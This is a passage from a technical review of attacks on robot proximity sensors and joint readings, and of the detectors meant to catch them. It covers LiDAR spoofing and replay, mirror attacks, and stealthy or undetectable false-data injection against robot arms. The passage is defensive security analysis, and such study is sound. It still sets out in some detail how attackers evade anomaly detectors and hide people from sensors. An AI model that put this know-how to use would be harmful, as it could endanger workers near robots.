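| Slow drift | missed / missed | missed / missed | missed / missed | 85 / 90 |
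| **Detected, of 20** | **10** | **15** | **16** | **18** |

Together the detectors caught the attack in 59 of the 80 runs, or 74%. The average delay in those 59 runs was 21 scans, or 3.5 s.

### What the detectors missed

Missing values were the easiest attack to detect, probably because of how Rivera and colleagues stored them. They scaled distances to between 0 and 1 and recorded a missing value as 2. If an object 3 m away has a stored value of 0.2, replacing it with a missing value changes the number by 1.8, nine times as much as replacing it with a zero.

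The smallest detector missed the 10% scaling but caught the 5 cm offset, even though the scaling changes any distance over 0.5 m by more than 5 cm. One possible reason is that scaling keeps straight walls straight, so the scan still looks like a room, only larger or smaller. Adding 5 cm to every distance bends the walls slightly.

No detector caught the replay of a single scan. The robots in the training data often stood still, for example while waiting for new goals after a map update, and a robot that stands still receives almost the same scan repeatedly. The network had therefore learned that an unchanging scan is normal. This attack would be particularly dangerous near people, because the replayed scan would not show anyone who walked up after the replay began.

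Rivera and colleagues suggest also giving the detector the time of each message or data from another sensor. For example, if the wheels are turning but the scans don't change, something is wrong. This comparison would not help with a fixed scanner beside a cobot, because the scanner may face the same empty floor for hours.

Only the largest detector caught the slow drift, after 85 scans (about 14 s) in the house and 90 scans (about 15 s) in the maze. Noise hid each step, so the steps had to add up to a noticeable change across the 100-scan memory. The smaller detectors presumably lost that change in compression. Rivera and colleagues don't give the speed of the drift, and a slower drift might not have changed the readings enough within 100 scans to raise an alarm.

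Soon after an attack is detected, false scans fill the memory and the rebuilding error returns to normal, although the attack is still going on. The software must therefore hold the alarm, and the robot must not rely on its scanner, until someone has returned the robot to a safe state. Otherwise, an operator who looked at the score 20 seconds later might find nothing wrong.

### The 99% and the 10%

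The paper's abstract reports "a 99% True Positive rate and a 10% False Negative rate" at a compression rate of 83%. That compression rate is 600 divided by 720, so the figures are for the detector that compresses the data least. The true-positive rate is the detection rate, and the false-negative rate is the share missed. The two must add up to 100% if they are counted in the same unit, but here they add up to 109%.

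The largest detector's false-negative rate of 10% matches the table. It missed only one of the ten attack types, the replay of a single scan, in both buildings, which is 2 of 20 runs. Rivera and colleagues give a false-negative rate of 50% for the smallest detector, which matches its 10 misses in 20 runs. Both rates are shares of attacks, so the largest detector caught 90% of attacks and the smallest caught 50%.

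The 99% must measure something else. Rivera and colleagues define it as an error above the threshold during an attack and say they determined it "statistically". But they report 99% for both detectors, although one missed five times as many attacks as the other. The figure is also unlikely to be the share of attacked scans that raised an alarm, because the error fell back to normal while the attacks continued.

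The figure may come from the threshold. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 99.7% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean. That would be the expected share of normal scans that raise no alarm, and it doesn't measure how many attacks the detector catches. This explanation is a guess, but the table supports only the 90% figure.

Rivera and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. Each recording was normal until about halfway through, so they could have made a first estimate by counting the alarms in that part.

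### How far the results apply to people

Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they used only simulated data and ran few experiments. Each attack appeared once in each building, so the table cannot show how much the results depend on the starting time or the robot's route. The detectors worked in the maze, which they had not trained on, but they were usually no faster there than in the house and sometimes slower.

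The simulations contained moving objects, but Rivera and colleagues mention no people. They assumed that nothing would appear close to a robot without first approaching from farther away. A worker who steps out from behind a shelf breaks that assumption and might trigger a false alarm. Training the network on many such moments could reduce those alarms, but it might then also accept false scans in which objects suddenly appear or disappear.

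None of the ten attacks specifically removed one person from an otherwise true scan. Removing a person 2 m away would change only about 4% of the distances. The single-sector and discrete-spoofer attacks come closest to this, and three of the four detectors caught both, with delays of 5 to 50 scans. It isn't clear that these detectors would catch a well-made false background where a person is standing.

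Researchers have continued to use autoencoders on robots. *Detection of Anomalous Behavior in Robot Systems Based on Machine Learning*, a 2025 paper, cites an autoencoder that combines readings from several sensors to detect anomalies while a robot feeds a person. More recent work on scanner spoofing has mostly used other checks, such as comparing the scanner's readings with those of a second sensor.

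### Spoofing a scanner with a laser

Rivera and colleagues wrote the false values directly into their recordings, so their study does not show whether someone could produce them from outside. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) aimed a real laser at a scanner and an inertial sensor mounted together, as on a mobile robot. They targeted scan matching, in which a robot estimates its movement by lining up each new scan with earlier ones.

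The laser created a false wall that moved towards and away from the scanner. Scan-matching software usually rejects points that jump too far between scans, so Nagata and colleagues kept the wall's movement just within that limit. In simulation, the attack shifted the robot's estimated position by at least 3 m in 87% of trials on average, compared with 23% for a false wall that stood still.

In real indoor tests, the attack succeeded in close to 100% of trials against each of the three scan-matching programs. Each rate comes from 100 runs of the software on the same recorded data, with different random settings. The rates therefore measure how consistently the software fails on that data, not how often an attacker could aim the laser well enough to produce it.

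Nagata and colleagues also built a defence that compares the direction and speed estimated from the scans with those from inertial sensors, similar to what Rivera and colleagues had proposed against replay attacks. In simulation, it detected 97% of attack samples (recall), and 96% of its alarms were correct (precision). Precision depends on how much of the test data contains an attack, so this doesn't mean that 4% of normal samples raise an alarm. They tuned the detector on simulated attacks and tested it on different routes, but did not report a detection rate from the real indoor trial.

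This defence protects the robot's estimate of its own position. If an attacker erased one person from the scan and left the walls unchanged, that estimate would barely change and wouldn't conflict with the inertial sensor's readings. After an alarm, the robot continues on its inertial sensors, which can't measure the distance to a person, so near people it would have to stop or use another proximity sensor.

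Creating a false object close to a robot is harder. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined 121 papers on self-driving cars, ground robots and drones, and concluded that spoofing an object less than 5 m away remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detection software. Much of a cobot's workspace lies within that range, so false obstacles are less of a concern there. The finding offers less reassurance about hidden people, because an attacker can make a real object disappear without creating a convincing false one.

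One way to do this is to flood the scanner with rapid laser pulses that mask the true echo. Many newer scanners vary the timing of their pulses or mark them to recognise their own light. Nagata and colleagues recommend such scanners against injected walls. But *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, a 2026 paper on road vehicles, cites earlier evidence that vehicles with these features can still miss pedestrians during flooding.

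A chip design in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) changes the marking unpredictably with every pulse, so an attacker who knows the method still can't copy the next one. Defenders can typically detect flooding from an abrupt change in the density of the measured points, according to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026). A robot that stopped whenever it detected such a change would lose working time, but it would not drive on as if the floor were empty.

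### Mirrors

A mirror reflects the scanner's own pulses, so they carry the correct marking when they return. An attack with a mirror also needs no laser, power supply or timing. Most experiments so far have been done on road vehicles, whose scanners and software differ from those in a robot cell.

In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a road-vehicle study, mirrors created phantom obstacles and hid a real traffic cone. To hide the cone, the researchers angled the mirrors so that beams that would have hit it reached the ground instead. The software received plausible distances to the ground where the cone stood. Because this leaves no gap in the scan, a detector that looks for gaps could easily miss it.

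Moving mirrors can also mislead scan matching. The attack in *MirrorDrift* (2026) caused position errors of at least 3.4 m in three widely used programs. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used a laser to produce similar errors, above 4.2 m, on ground vehicles in a self-driving setting.

*MirrorGuard* (2026) is a defence for road vehicles that removes phantom points before the driving software uses them. In 216 real scans containing a phantom, one object detector labelled it a car 13 times and another did so 4 times. With the defence, neither did. A phantom can make the vehicle stop even if it isn't labelled a car, because the planning software stops for any obstacle in its path. The phantom filled an average of 9.8 cells of the vehicle's obstacle map, and the defence reduced that to 2.0.

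Removing phantom points prevents needless stops, but it cannot reveal a person hidden by a mirror. A filter that deletes points near people also needs its own strict test, because deleting a real person's points would be worse than leaving a phantom.

### Scans falsified on the robot's network

ROS 2, a widely used set of open-source robot software, passes scans between programs as messages. Unless the operator turns on ROS 2's security features, an attacker with access to the robot's network can send false scans without aiming anything at the scanner.

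In *LiDAR Spoofing for Compromising SLAM on ROS2 Using Statistical Beam Adjustment*, Schaefer, Lam and colleagues (2026) fed false LiDAR distance readings to a small wheeled robot, in simulation and on real hardware. They shortened the distances by about 10% while imitating the timing and normal variation of true scans. The robot's map developed structural errors of 5 to 10 m.

Schaefer and colleagues argue that threshold checks and comparisons with wheel data would miss their attack, but they did not test a trained detector. Rivera and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this argument, since three of their four detectors caught a 10% scaling in both buildings, though only after 25 to 75 scans. Schaefer and colleagues' false scans may be harder to catch because they imitate normal variation, but some of the published example readings fell from about 3.2 m to 0.6 m, which is a large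 change.

A uniform 10% reduction would also make the robot appear to move less than it did. If the robot drove 1 m straight towards a wall, the measured distance would fall by only 0.9 m. Accurate wheel measurements could in principle reveal that difference, although wheel slip would make it harder to detect.

Authenticating messages is the more direct defence. *RIPA* (2026), which studies false scans sent to robots controlled by language models, describes authentication as a simple fix that operators often don't use. It also says that an attacker who can send false scans to an unprotected robot can usually send it movement commands too. Sending those commands is therefore often simpler than spoofing the scans.

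When Schaefer and colleagues tried this fix by turning on the security features, the message rate in their set-up fell from 377.5 to 23.5 per second, and the mapping software stopped working. Authentication would also fail against malicious code inside the scanner, the attack that *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* examines, because the false scans would come from the genuine device.

Some attacks on proximity protection leave the scans untouched. Rapid7's *cve 2020 10276* describes a robot whose safety controller had an easily found default password. An intruder could upload a program that disabled the emergency stop for close objects while navigation continued normally. A detector that examined only the scans would miss this attack because every distance would be correct.

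### Smaller proximity sensors

Ultrasonic sensors measure distance by timing the echo of a sound pulse. An outside sound source can block the reading or partly control it, but controlling it generally requires knowing when the sensor sends its pulses. Gahm, Haller and Kriesten (2026), in *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment and Experimental Validation of Automotive Ultrasonic Sensors*, found that physical changes to a road-vehicle sensor's surroundings seriously degraded its signal but did not completely prevent it from detecting objects in the configuration tested. The results might differ for a robot with a different sensor in a cluttered room.

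Small time-of-flight sensors can fit on a robot arm. In *Efficient Detection of Objects Near a Robot Manipulator via Miniature Time-of-Flight Sensors*, Sifferman, Gupta and Gleicher (2025) mounted one on a UR5 cobot, facing along the arm. The sensor sends out infrared light and records how much returns after each short delay. Because the arm is always in view, they first recorded its reflections with nothing else nearby, taking 50 measurements in each of 2,304 joint positions, which took about 10 hours.

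The software compares each new measurement with the one predicted for the arm alone. It reports an object when at least four neighbouring time intervals, each equivalent to about 1.4 cm of distance, differ too much from that prediction. Like the autoencoder, it detects departures from normal data, but here the departure may be a person's hand. Extra light would therefore tend to cause a false detection. To hide the hand, an attacker would have to make the measurement look like one of the arm alone.

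False joint positions might be another way to do so, because the software would then compare the measurement with the wrong expectation. Sifferman and colleagues did not test attacks or connect the sensor to the robot's controls. They found that the arm's shiny aluminium acted as a mirror and caused false detections of objects outside the sensor's view, so they covered the metal with masking tape. The sensor delivered only 3.5 measurements a second, which would leave nearly 0.3 s between readings if a robot relied on it to stop.

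The accuracy of these sensors also varies without any attack. *On the characterisation of the time-of-flight VL53L5CX sensor by stmicroelectronics* describes laboratory tests of three small sensors on a robot arm and notes that their accuracy and reliability depend on operating conditions and the target. A threshold that catches a 5 cm false offset under favourable conditions might cause constant false alarms when the conditions or the target change.

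## False joint positions that stay below the alarm threshold

Gualandi and Papadopoulos (2026), in *From Passive Monitoring to Active Defence*, calculated how far a stealthy attack on the joint readings could drive a simulated robot arm off course. The tip of the arm ended up more than 3.5 m from where it should have been, and their detector never raised an alarm. They also designed a defence that cut the largest deviation to 1.5 m.

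### How the detector scores a reading

The detector uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and speed from noisy readings. Every 3 ms, the filter predicts the joint angles from its previous estimate and the latest command to the motors. It then compares the prediction with the encoder readings and moves its estimate part of the way towards them, with a smaller correction for a noisier encoder. If it predicts 30.0° and the encoder reports 30.6°, the new estimate might be 30.1°.

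The residual in this example is 0.6°. An arm with six joints has six residuals at every step, and the detector combines them into one score. For a single joint, the score is the residual divided by its usual size, then squared, so a residual three times the usual size scores 9. For all six joints together, the score is

$$z = r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r$$

where $r$ is the list of residuals and $\Sigma$, their covariance matrix, describes how large they usually are and how closely they vary together. Without an attack, the score averages 6, or one for each joint.

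Single scores vary widely, so the detector adds up the latest 100, which cover 0.3 s. This sum averages 600. If the noise follows a bell curve and the filter's model of the arm is correct, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution, which describes the sum of squares of independent bell-curve values (here 600). A chi-squared table gives the threshold for any false-alarm probability, as Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017) explain in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*. Gualandi and Papadopoulos chose a probability of one in a million per sample, which gives a threshold of 779.28. They incorrectly convert this probability into one false alarm in 0.95 years.

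Consecutive sums share 99 of their 100 scores, so false alarms tend to cluster. Gualandi and Papadopoulos note in another version of their paper that the average wait for the first false alarm is therefore at least a million samples, and often close to that.

The detector works well against sudden errors. The simulated encoders have typical noise of 0.01 radians, or about 0.57°. A false jump of 11° in one joint would add nearly 400 to the sum and probably raise an alarm at once.

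### Why a slowly growing error escapes

Suppose a joint should hold still at 30°, and an attacker makes its reading 0.1° too high. The error is much smaller than the noise, so the residual barely changes. The controller moves the joint back until the reading is 30.0°, which puts the true angle at 29.9°. The filter now expects 30.0° and receives 30.0°, so the error no longer affects the residual. The attacker can then add another 0.1°. After 100 additions, the joint is at 20°, while the reading is still about 30°.

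The controller is working properly, but it acts on false readings and so moves the arm to the wrong place. The residual is the difference between the latest reading and the filter's prediction. The filter has already adjusted that prediction to earlier false readings, so the residual does not measure how far the reported position is from the true one.

Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, describe a weakness known as integrator vulnerability. In a system that accumulates its inputs, a constant false offset can stop affecting the residual while it continues to affect the system. The detector then has only a short time after each change in the offset to catch the attack. Introducing the offset gradually makes the attack even harder to catch. If the first step is a tenth of the full offset, their measure of the attack's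 detectability at that moment falls to a hundredth.

Dong and Teixeira prove that the Kalman filter is already the best choice for that first moment, whichever sensors the attacker controls, so tuning the filter differently would not help then. Other settings can improve detection later, but Dong and Teixeira's method for the long run excludes systems with this kind of accumulation, such as the simulated arm.

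A common control method makes robot arms vulnerable to false joint readings. The controller calculates the motor torques needed to cancel the arm's weight and the forces between its moving parts. With those forces cancelled, a joint speeds up when pushed and keeps moving after the push ends. Only the controller pulls the joint back to its proper angle, and it relies on the sensor readings to do so.

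Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*. If an attacker controls all the sensor data and the system does not settle by itself, an undetected attack can make the estimation error grow without limit. They recommend adding a local controller that stabilises the machine, so that the remote controller works with a system that does settle. On a robot arm, this would help if the local controller received true encoder readings and the attacker could alter only the copies sent to the remote controller, but not if the encoders themselves gave both controllers false readings.

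### Six seconds under attack

The simulated arm moved in a plane and had six links with a total length of 3 m. Its task was to hold its tip still. The attacker wanted to move the tip along a smooth path to a point about 3.57 m away, starting and ending at rest. Plots of the attack cover 2,000 steps, or 6 s.

At each step, the attacker chose the change in the false readings that would bring the arm's movement closest to this path. The one constraint for staying hidden was a score of at most 7.79 per step. This is the threshold of 779.28 divided by the 100 scores in the window, so no sum of 100 scores could exceed the threshold. (The paper describes the divisor as the length of the attack, but the number matches the window.)

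| | No defence | Passive detector | Active defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest distance from the intended position | 3.58 m | 3.68 m | 1.5 m |
| Root-mean-square distance from the intended position | 2.22 m | 2.2 m | 0.82 m |
| Largest distance from the attacker's path | 0.05 m | 0.28 m | 2.21 m |
| Average size of the acceleration commands | 0.44 rad/s² | 0.46 rad/s² | 0.06 rad/s² |

The passive detector, which only raises alarms, made the attack less precise but did not prevent it. The arm's tip strayed up to 0.28 m from the attacker's path, compared with 0.05 m without the detector, but still reached its destination. The largest departure from the intended position was slightly greater than without the detector, presumably because the arm followed the attacker's path less accurately.

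The movement would be dangerous near a person. The tip covered about 3.6 m in 6 s, an average of 0.6 m/s, while its reported position stayed close to the intended one. If a cell recalculated the protective distance from joint readings that showed the arm standing still, the distance would fall from the 1.04 m of the earlier worked example to 0.31 m. A scanner's fixed protective field would not shrink in this way, but the arm might move beyond the area the field was designed to cover.

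### A lower threshold or a longer window

One response is to make the detector stricter, which the window of 100 samples already does. A detector that judged each sample separately would need a threshold of about 38 for the same false-alarm probability, so an attacker could keep the score at 38 instead of 7.79. Because the score grows with the square of the residual, the window cuts the largest permitted residual by a little more than half.

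A still longer window would add little. Tunga and colleagues show that, as the window grows, the attacker's allowance per step approaches the normal average, which is 6 for this arm. Going from 7.79 to 6 would reduce the permitted residual by only 12%, and a longer window could delay some alarms. They simulated a chemical reactor, which settles by itself, so the allowance also limited the final damage. For an arm that doesn't settle, a smaller allowance may mainly slow the attacker down.

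Lowering the threshold also reduces the error an attacker can cause. Stafström and colleagues simulated 1,000 randomly generated stable systems and found that the threshold could often be set a quarter below the level that rules out false alarms without causing many of them. But their proofs suggest that a threshold low enough to guarantee that an attack does no more harm than ordinary noise will usually cause some false alarms.

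The same researchers also tried a wider safety margin. Their example used a safety filter, a program that overrides any command that would take a system outside a safe region. When the filter allowed for an estimation error of up to 1.22 units, enough for ordinary noise, a stealthy attack shifted the estimate so that the filter did not intervene, and the system left the safe region. The system stayed safe when the filter allowed for 19.37 units, the worst error possible under attack. But a margin 16 times as large could make a machine much less useful, and no finite margin would be enough for a system that doesn't settle by itself.

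Checking for scores that are too low might be a more promising change. In normal operation, about a quarter of single scores should exceed 7.79. In the simulated attack on the passive detector, none did in 2,000 steps, which would be practically impossible by chance. A two-sided threshold, like the one Rivera and colleagues used, might therefore have caught this attack, but Gualandi and Papadopoulos did not test one. An attacker who knew about the rule could try to imitate normal variation, so the rule would probably make the attack harder but not impossible.

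### Predicting the arm's position from commands alone

The active defence adds a second prediction, which starts from the Kalman filter's estimate and then uses only the commands to calculate where the arm should be. In the example where the joint drifts from 30° to 20°, the controller's commands caused the drift, so this second prediction also falls to about 20°. The Kalman estimate, which follows the false readings, stays near 30°. Each false reading adds only a little to the difference between the two, but the difference grows as the false readings continue.

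The defence turns this disagreement into another chi-squared score. The score covers the position and speed of six joints, so it averages 12 in normal work. The defence multiplies the commanded accelerations by a factor that falls from 1 towards 0 as the score rises. The factor is still 0.999 at a score of about 51, so small disagreements have almost no effect. With the published settings, it works out at roughly 0.8 at a score of 100, 0.37 at 121 and less than 0.01 at 150, which nearly switches off the commands.

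For the first 250 steps, or 0.75 s, the attack proceeded much as it had without the defence. Then the disagreement grew and the defence began to weaken the commands. The attacker briefly increased the false readings to the limit of 7.79, but this increased the disagreement and weakened the commands further. The average command was 87% smaller than with the passive detector alone.

The largest departure fell by only 59%, to 1.5 m, which is far enough to hit someone standing well outside the arm's intended position. One likely reason is that the defence scales down accelerations, not speeds. An arm that is already moving will coast, because the commands that would brake it are scaled down too. If the attacker's path was a straight line lasting the full 6 s, the planned speed at step 250 was about 0.2 m/s, and coasting at that speed until the end would cover another 1.1 m. A real arm would slow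 sooner because of friction, which the model doesn't include.

Near people, it would make more sense for a high disagreement score to trigger a protective stop with the brakes. The score would then also serve as an alarm whose detection delay could be measured. Gualandi and Papadopoulos did not test this. A false stop would also lose more working time than briefly weakening the commands, so the threshold would need to balance detection delay against lost working time.

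### The cost in normal work

In theory, the defence barely reduces the arm's commands when there is no attack. Gualandi and Papadopoulos chose the settings so that a command keeps at least 99.9% of its size in all but one sample in a million. At 3 ms per sample, a larger reduction occurs about once every 50 minutes and lasts for a moment. The scaling also leaves the torques that hold up the arm's weight unchanged, so a false detection should not make the arm drop.

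This guarantee depends on the model being right. The simulation results include no run without an attack, so only the calculation supports the claim that normal performance is preserved. The calculation assumes that the noise has a known, bell-shaped distribution and that the arm does exactly what its commands imply. A heavier workpiece than expected, worn gears or friction could make the arm depart from the command-only prediction, and so could a person leaning on the arm or guiding it by hand, as people normally do near a cobot. The defence might then weaken the commands even though every sensor reading was correct.

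The command-only prediction also drifts, because small errors accumulate without sensor readings to correct them. The defence therefore resets it to the Kalman estimate at intervals. If a reset happens during an attack, the prediction adopts the false position and the accumulated disagreement disappears. Frequent resets would suit a slow attacker, who could add a little error after each one. But if resets are rare, normal drift grows larger and the defence has to tolerate more disagreement. The paper gives no reset interval, and its analysis assumes that the latest reset took place when the attack began.

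Gualandi and Papadopoulos prove that the arm remains stable if the scaling factor stays constant at any value above zero. In practice the factor changes from step to step, and they leave whether the arm remains stable then for future work.

### An all-knowing attacker and a simulated arm

The attacker in the simulation knows everything about the arm, its controller, the filter and both defences, and can change all six joint readings at every step. Few real attackers would know this much. Calculating each change took 40 ms on a standard solver, but the readings are only 3 ms apart, so an attacker would also need a faster method or have to prepare the attack in advance.

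It is still sensible to test a defence against a strong attacker, because a secret threshold may leak and an insider may know the system well. But this attacker was not the strongest possible, because the calculation optimised one step at a time and followed one fixed path. An attacker who planned further ahead, or who wanted only a short, fast movement before the scaling took effect, might cause more harm. The 1.5 m comes from one attack and is not an upper limit on the harm.

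The encoder noise may have made the attack easier than it would be on a real arm. An error of 0.57° at the base of a 3 m arm moves the tip by 3 cm, about a thousand times the UR5e's positioning error. With less noise, the same score would correspond to a much smaller residual, so the attacker would probably have to move the arm more slowly, which would give people and other safeguards more time to react.

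The model also assumes that the controller exactly cancels the arm's weight and internal forces throughout the attack. A controller normally calculates that cancellation from the joint angles, but by the end of this attack the tip had swung about 100° around the base while its reported position hardly changed. A controller using the false angles would apply the wrong torques, and the arm would move in ways the model did not predict. That might expose the attack or make the arm harder to control. The assumption is more reasonable if a local controller cancels the forces using the true angles and the attacker alters only the readings sent to a remote controller.

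Only a physical test could settle these points. Gualandi and Papadopoulos have published their simulation code, so other researchers could at least simulate the attack with realistic noise, friction and contact before trying it on a real arm.

### Attacks that leave no trace in the data

The active defence assumes that the attacker cannot alter the commands. Ueda and Blevins (2024), in *Affine Transformation-based Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks*, drop that assumption. Their attacker sits between a robot and its remote controller and changes both the commands sent to the robot and the readings it sends back.

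Suppose the controller orders a joint to turn by 10°. The attacker halves the command, so the joint turns by 5°, and then doubles the measured movement, so the controller receives the 10° it expects. The controller's commands and readings are then the same as in a normal run, so a detector that uses only these data cannot identify the attack, whatever its threshold or training. The active defence would also fail if it ran at the controller's end, because the prediction made from the commands alone would match the false readings.

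Ueda and Blevins tested the idea on a six-joint FANUC industrial arm meant to draw a smiling face. In three attacks, they changed the size of the joint movements, reversed them or mixed the movements of different joints. The arm drew the wrong figure each time, but the average position error that the controller observed was 1.7 mm in all three attacks, the same as without an attack.

For comparison, they also changed the commands without hiding the effect in the readings. An adaptive detector, which estimates how strongly an attacker has scaled the commands, detected the change and corrected for it. The observed error averaged 2.3 mm, mostly because the detector took a moment to adjust. It detected none of the three disguised attacks.

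The experiment shows that the mathematics works on a physical arm, but not how easily someone could get into a factory network to carry out the attack. The paper reports no repeated runs, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

### What these attacks need

For the attack to leave no trace, the change to the readings must exactly undo the change to the commands. The first false reading must also match the arm's true starting pose, so the attacker has to know that pose. The attacker cannot add a constant amount to the commands either, because the joints would then move when the controller had ordered no movement.

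The attack also requires the arm to move in proportion to its commands. Ueda and Blevins controlled the speed of each joint separately, as is common in industrial robots, so doubling a command doubled the movement. The attacker does not need to know how the controller calculates its commands or what task it is performing.

The disguise works only if the attacker can change both the commands and the readings. Authenticating the messages in one direction could therefore expose the attack, unless the attacker has taken over the device that sends or receives them. An altered movement may also trigger a fault by taking the arm to a joint limit or into a pose where it can no longer move freely in every direction. Contact could reveal the attack as well. If the arm hits a table that is not where the controller's calculations place it, the joints stop unexpectedly, and rescaling the readings alone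 would not hide this.

Encryption does not necessarily prevent such changes. Some systems use homomorphic encryption, which lets a controller calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. This property, called malleability, can also let an attacker multiply a number they cannot read. *Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks on Encrypted Bilateral Teleoperation System* (2024) extends the attack to such a system and demonstrates it on two linked robots, one in the United States and one in Japan.

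More complicated movement does not always prevent the attack either. Ueda and Kwon (2024), in *Perfectly Undetectable Reflection and Scaling False Data Injection Attacks via Affine Transformation*, tested a small wheeled robot whose direction of travel depends on its heading. That dependence limited the attacker's options, but the attacker could still mirror the path or change its size without being detected. In one test, the robot moved at 0.01 m/s while the controller observed the expected 0.02 m/s.

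Ueda and Kwon also explain why a defence called watermarking would fail against this attack. The defender adds a small random signal to the commands and checks that it reappears in the readings. The attacker's second change reverses the first, so the signal returns intact.

Ueda and Kwon propose instead that the robot calculate a number from its true position with a secret formula. The controller applies the same formula to the position it receives, and a mismatch suggests an attack. An attacker who rescales the position could also rescale the result of a simple formula to match, so they used a more irregular one. The robot's and controller's results differed clearly for both the mirrored and the rescaled path. Ueda and Kwon did not set an alarm threshold or measure a false-alarm rate.

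The formula protects the robot only while it stays secret. An attacker who intercepted 150 positions and results over 3 s could not reproduce it well enough, but 1,000 samples from a simulated path across the whole workspace gave a close approximation. Ueda and Kwon therefore suggest changing the formula's coefficients before each run. The method also depends on accurate encoder readings. If the encoders give false readings, both ends apply the formula to the same wrong position, and detecting the error requires a separate measurement, such as one from an independent camera.

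## Checking reported positions against a camera or protected hardware

A detector that reads only the robot's own data can check whether the data look normal, but not whether they are true. A recording of yesterday's work would look normal even if the robot were now doing something else. The Stuxnet malware exploited this weakness in industrial controllers by altering their commands while operators received a loop of ordinary sensor readings, as Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues recount in *ViSTR-GP* (2025).

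Pu, He and colleagues (2024), in *CORMAND2*, changed what seven robots from six manufacturers did while the factory's supervisory system received movement data that looked normal. Existing anomaly detectors did not allow for this because they assumed the movement data were authentic. Shen, Geng and colleagues, in *Seeing is Not Believing* (September 2026), found that the best of four checks on forged joint data flagged only 13% of attacks.

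A better check needs a second measurement that the attacker cannot change by the same means, as when touch readings are compared with motor current. For joint positions, the second measurement can come from a camera outside the robot or from a part of the controller that an intruder cannot reach.

### From a silhouette to joint angles

Aftabi and colleagues placed a camera above one of five Yaskawa arms in a laboratory production line that assembles a model rocket. The arm has six joints and repeated a task that took about 21 s, or 634 video frames.

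Their system, ViSTR-GP, first separates the arm from the background. Someone clicks on the arm three times in the first frame, and a tracking program follows it through the rest of the video. This produces a silhouette of 480 by 640 pixels for each frame. A short formula then converts the silhouette $X$ into six joint angles:

$$\hat{a} = B_h\,X\,B_w$$

The list $B_w$ holds one weight for each of the 640 columns and reduces each row of pixels to a single number. The table $B_h$ then combines the 480 resulting numbers, with different weights for each joint. The formula has 3,520 weights, whereas a separate weight for each combination of pixel and joint would require about 1.8 million. The smaller number helps because Aftabi and colleagues had only ten normal cycles to learn from.

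The formula doesn't use the arm's geometry. It works because the arm repeats the same poses every cycle, so a new task would presumably need new training data.

The typical error (root-mean-square) was 2.79°, compared with 6.19° for a small neural network doing the same job. Both figures were calculated over all ten normal cycles, which included the training data, so errors on new cycles may be larger.

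### Learning the normal gap

Much of the camera's 2.79° error repeats, because the arm has the same silhouette at the same point in each cycle. The detector learns this repeated error and subtracts it, which helps it catch attacks that change the angle by much less than 2.79°. For example, if an arm reaches 0.7 m, a turn of only 0.16° at the shoulder moves its tip by 0.2 cm.

For this it uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a whole curve and the uncertainty at each point along it. Here, the curve is the gap between the reported angle and the camera's estimate over a cycle. The expected gap at each frame is the average over the ten normal cycles. The model also learns how closely the gaps in neighbouring frames, and at different joints, vary together.

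Suppose the reported angle of one joint at frame 300 is normally 3.0° above the camera's estimate, give or take 0.3°. A gap of 3.2° would be unremarkable, while a gap of 1.5° would be suspicious even though it is smaller. The detector subtracts the expected gaps from the measured ones and combines the results for all six joints into a chi-squared score, as in the previous section. The score also allows for how uncertain the prediction is at that point in the cycle. The detector evaluates each frame separately, so a single score above the threshold raises an alarm.

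Aftabi and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.5% of normal frames. They describe the threshold both as the value from a chi-squared table, about 18.5 for six joints, and as the value that produced this rate on the normal cycles. These are probably different numbers. The published measures of fit imply that the score averaged about 18 on normal cycles, compared with 6 for a well-calibrated model. Unless a few very large scores pulled up the average, the table's threshold would flag far more than 0.5% of normal frames.

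Even the intended rate, about three flagged frames per cycle or 540 an hour, is high for a robot that stops at every alarm, although many of these frames would probably come in clusters. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false stops but delay detection by 0.03 s for each extra frame.

### Replayed readings on a real arm

For the attacks, Aftabi and colleagues reprogrammed the arm so that its gripper ended up 5, 1, 0.5 or 0.2 cm too low, while the detector received joint readings from a normal cycle. They ran each version three times. Each run had one clean cycle followed by three attacked ones, for a total of 36 attacked cycles.

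The tests compared ViSTR-GP with three simpler detectors. One kept the silhouette formula but replaced the Gaussian process with a fixed range for the gap throughout the cycle. Another kept the Gaussian process but estimated the angles with the neural network, and the third made both changes. All four detectors had thresholds set to raise false alarms on about 0.5% of normal frames.

ViSTR-GP raised the most alarms and had the shortest average delay at every size of shift. Its advantage was greatest at 0.2 and 0.5 cm, where it raised frequent alarms almost immediately. The detector that kept the silhouette formula but used a fixed range instead of the Gaussian process came second, so the better angle estimates seem to have contributed more. The detector without either component raised few alarms, and raised them late.

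The delays appear only as bars on a chart, so they can't be compared exactly with a robot's stopping time. An alarm after a long delay may also be due to chance, because a detector that flagged 0.5% of frames at random would raise its first alarm after 200 frames on average, or 6.7 s.

The quick alarms at a shift of 0.2 cm are slightly puzzling, because the altered programs differed mainly in the gripper's final position and the arm should have moved almost normally at the start of the cycle. A timing mismatch may explain them. The video and joint readings came from the same run in normal cycles but from different runs under attack. If a joint turns at 30° per second, a mismatch of one frame changes the gap by 1°, several times more than the 0.2 cm shift would.

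Aftabi and colleagues don't report a control test in which old readings are replayed during an unaltered movement. Such a test would show how much the detection depended on timing. Detecting a badly timed replay is still useful, but an attacker who aligned the recording more carefully might be harder to catch.

Shifts this small mainly threaten product quality, since the rocket's parts had a tolerance of 2 mm. An arm that leaves its path altogether is more dangerous to a person nearby. Aftabi and colleagues also recorded an attack of that kind, but they compared detectors only on the downward shifts.

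### A monitor inside the controller

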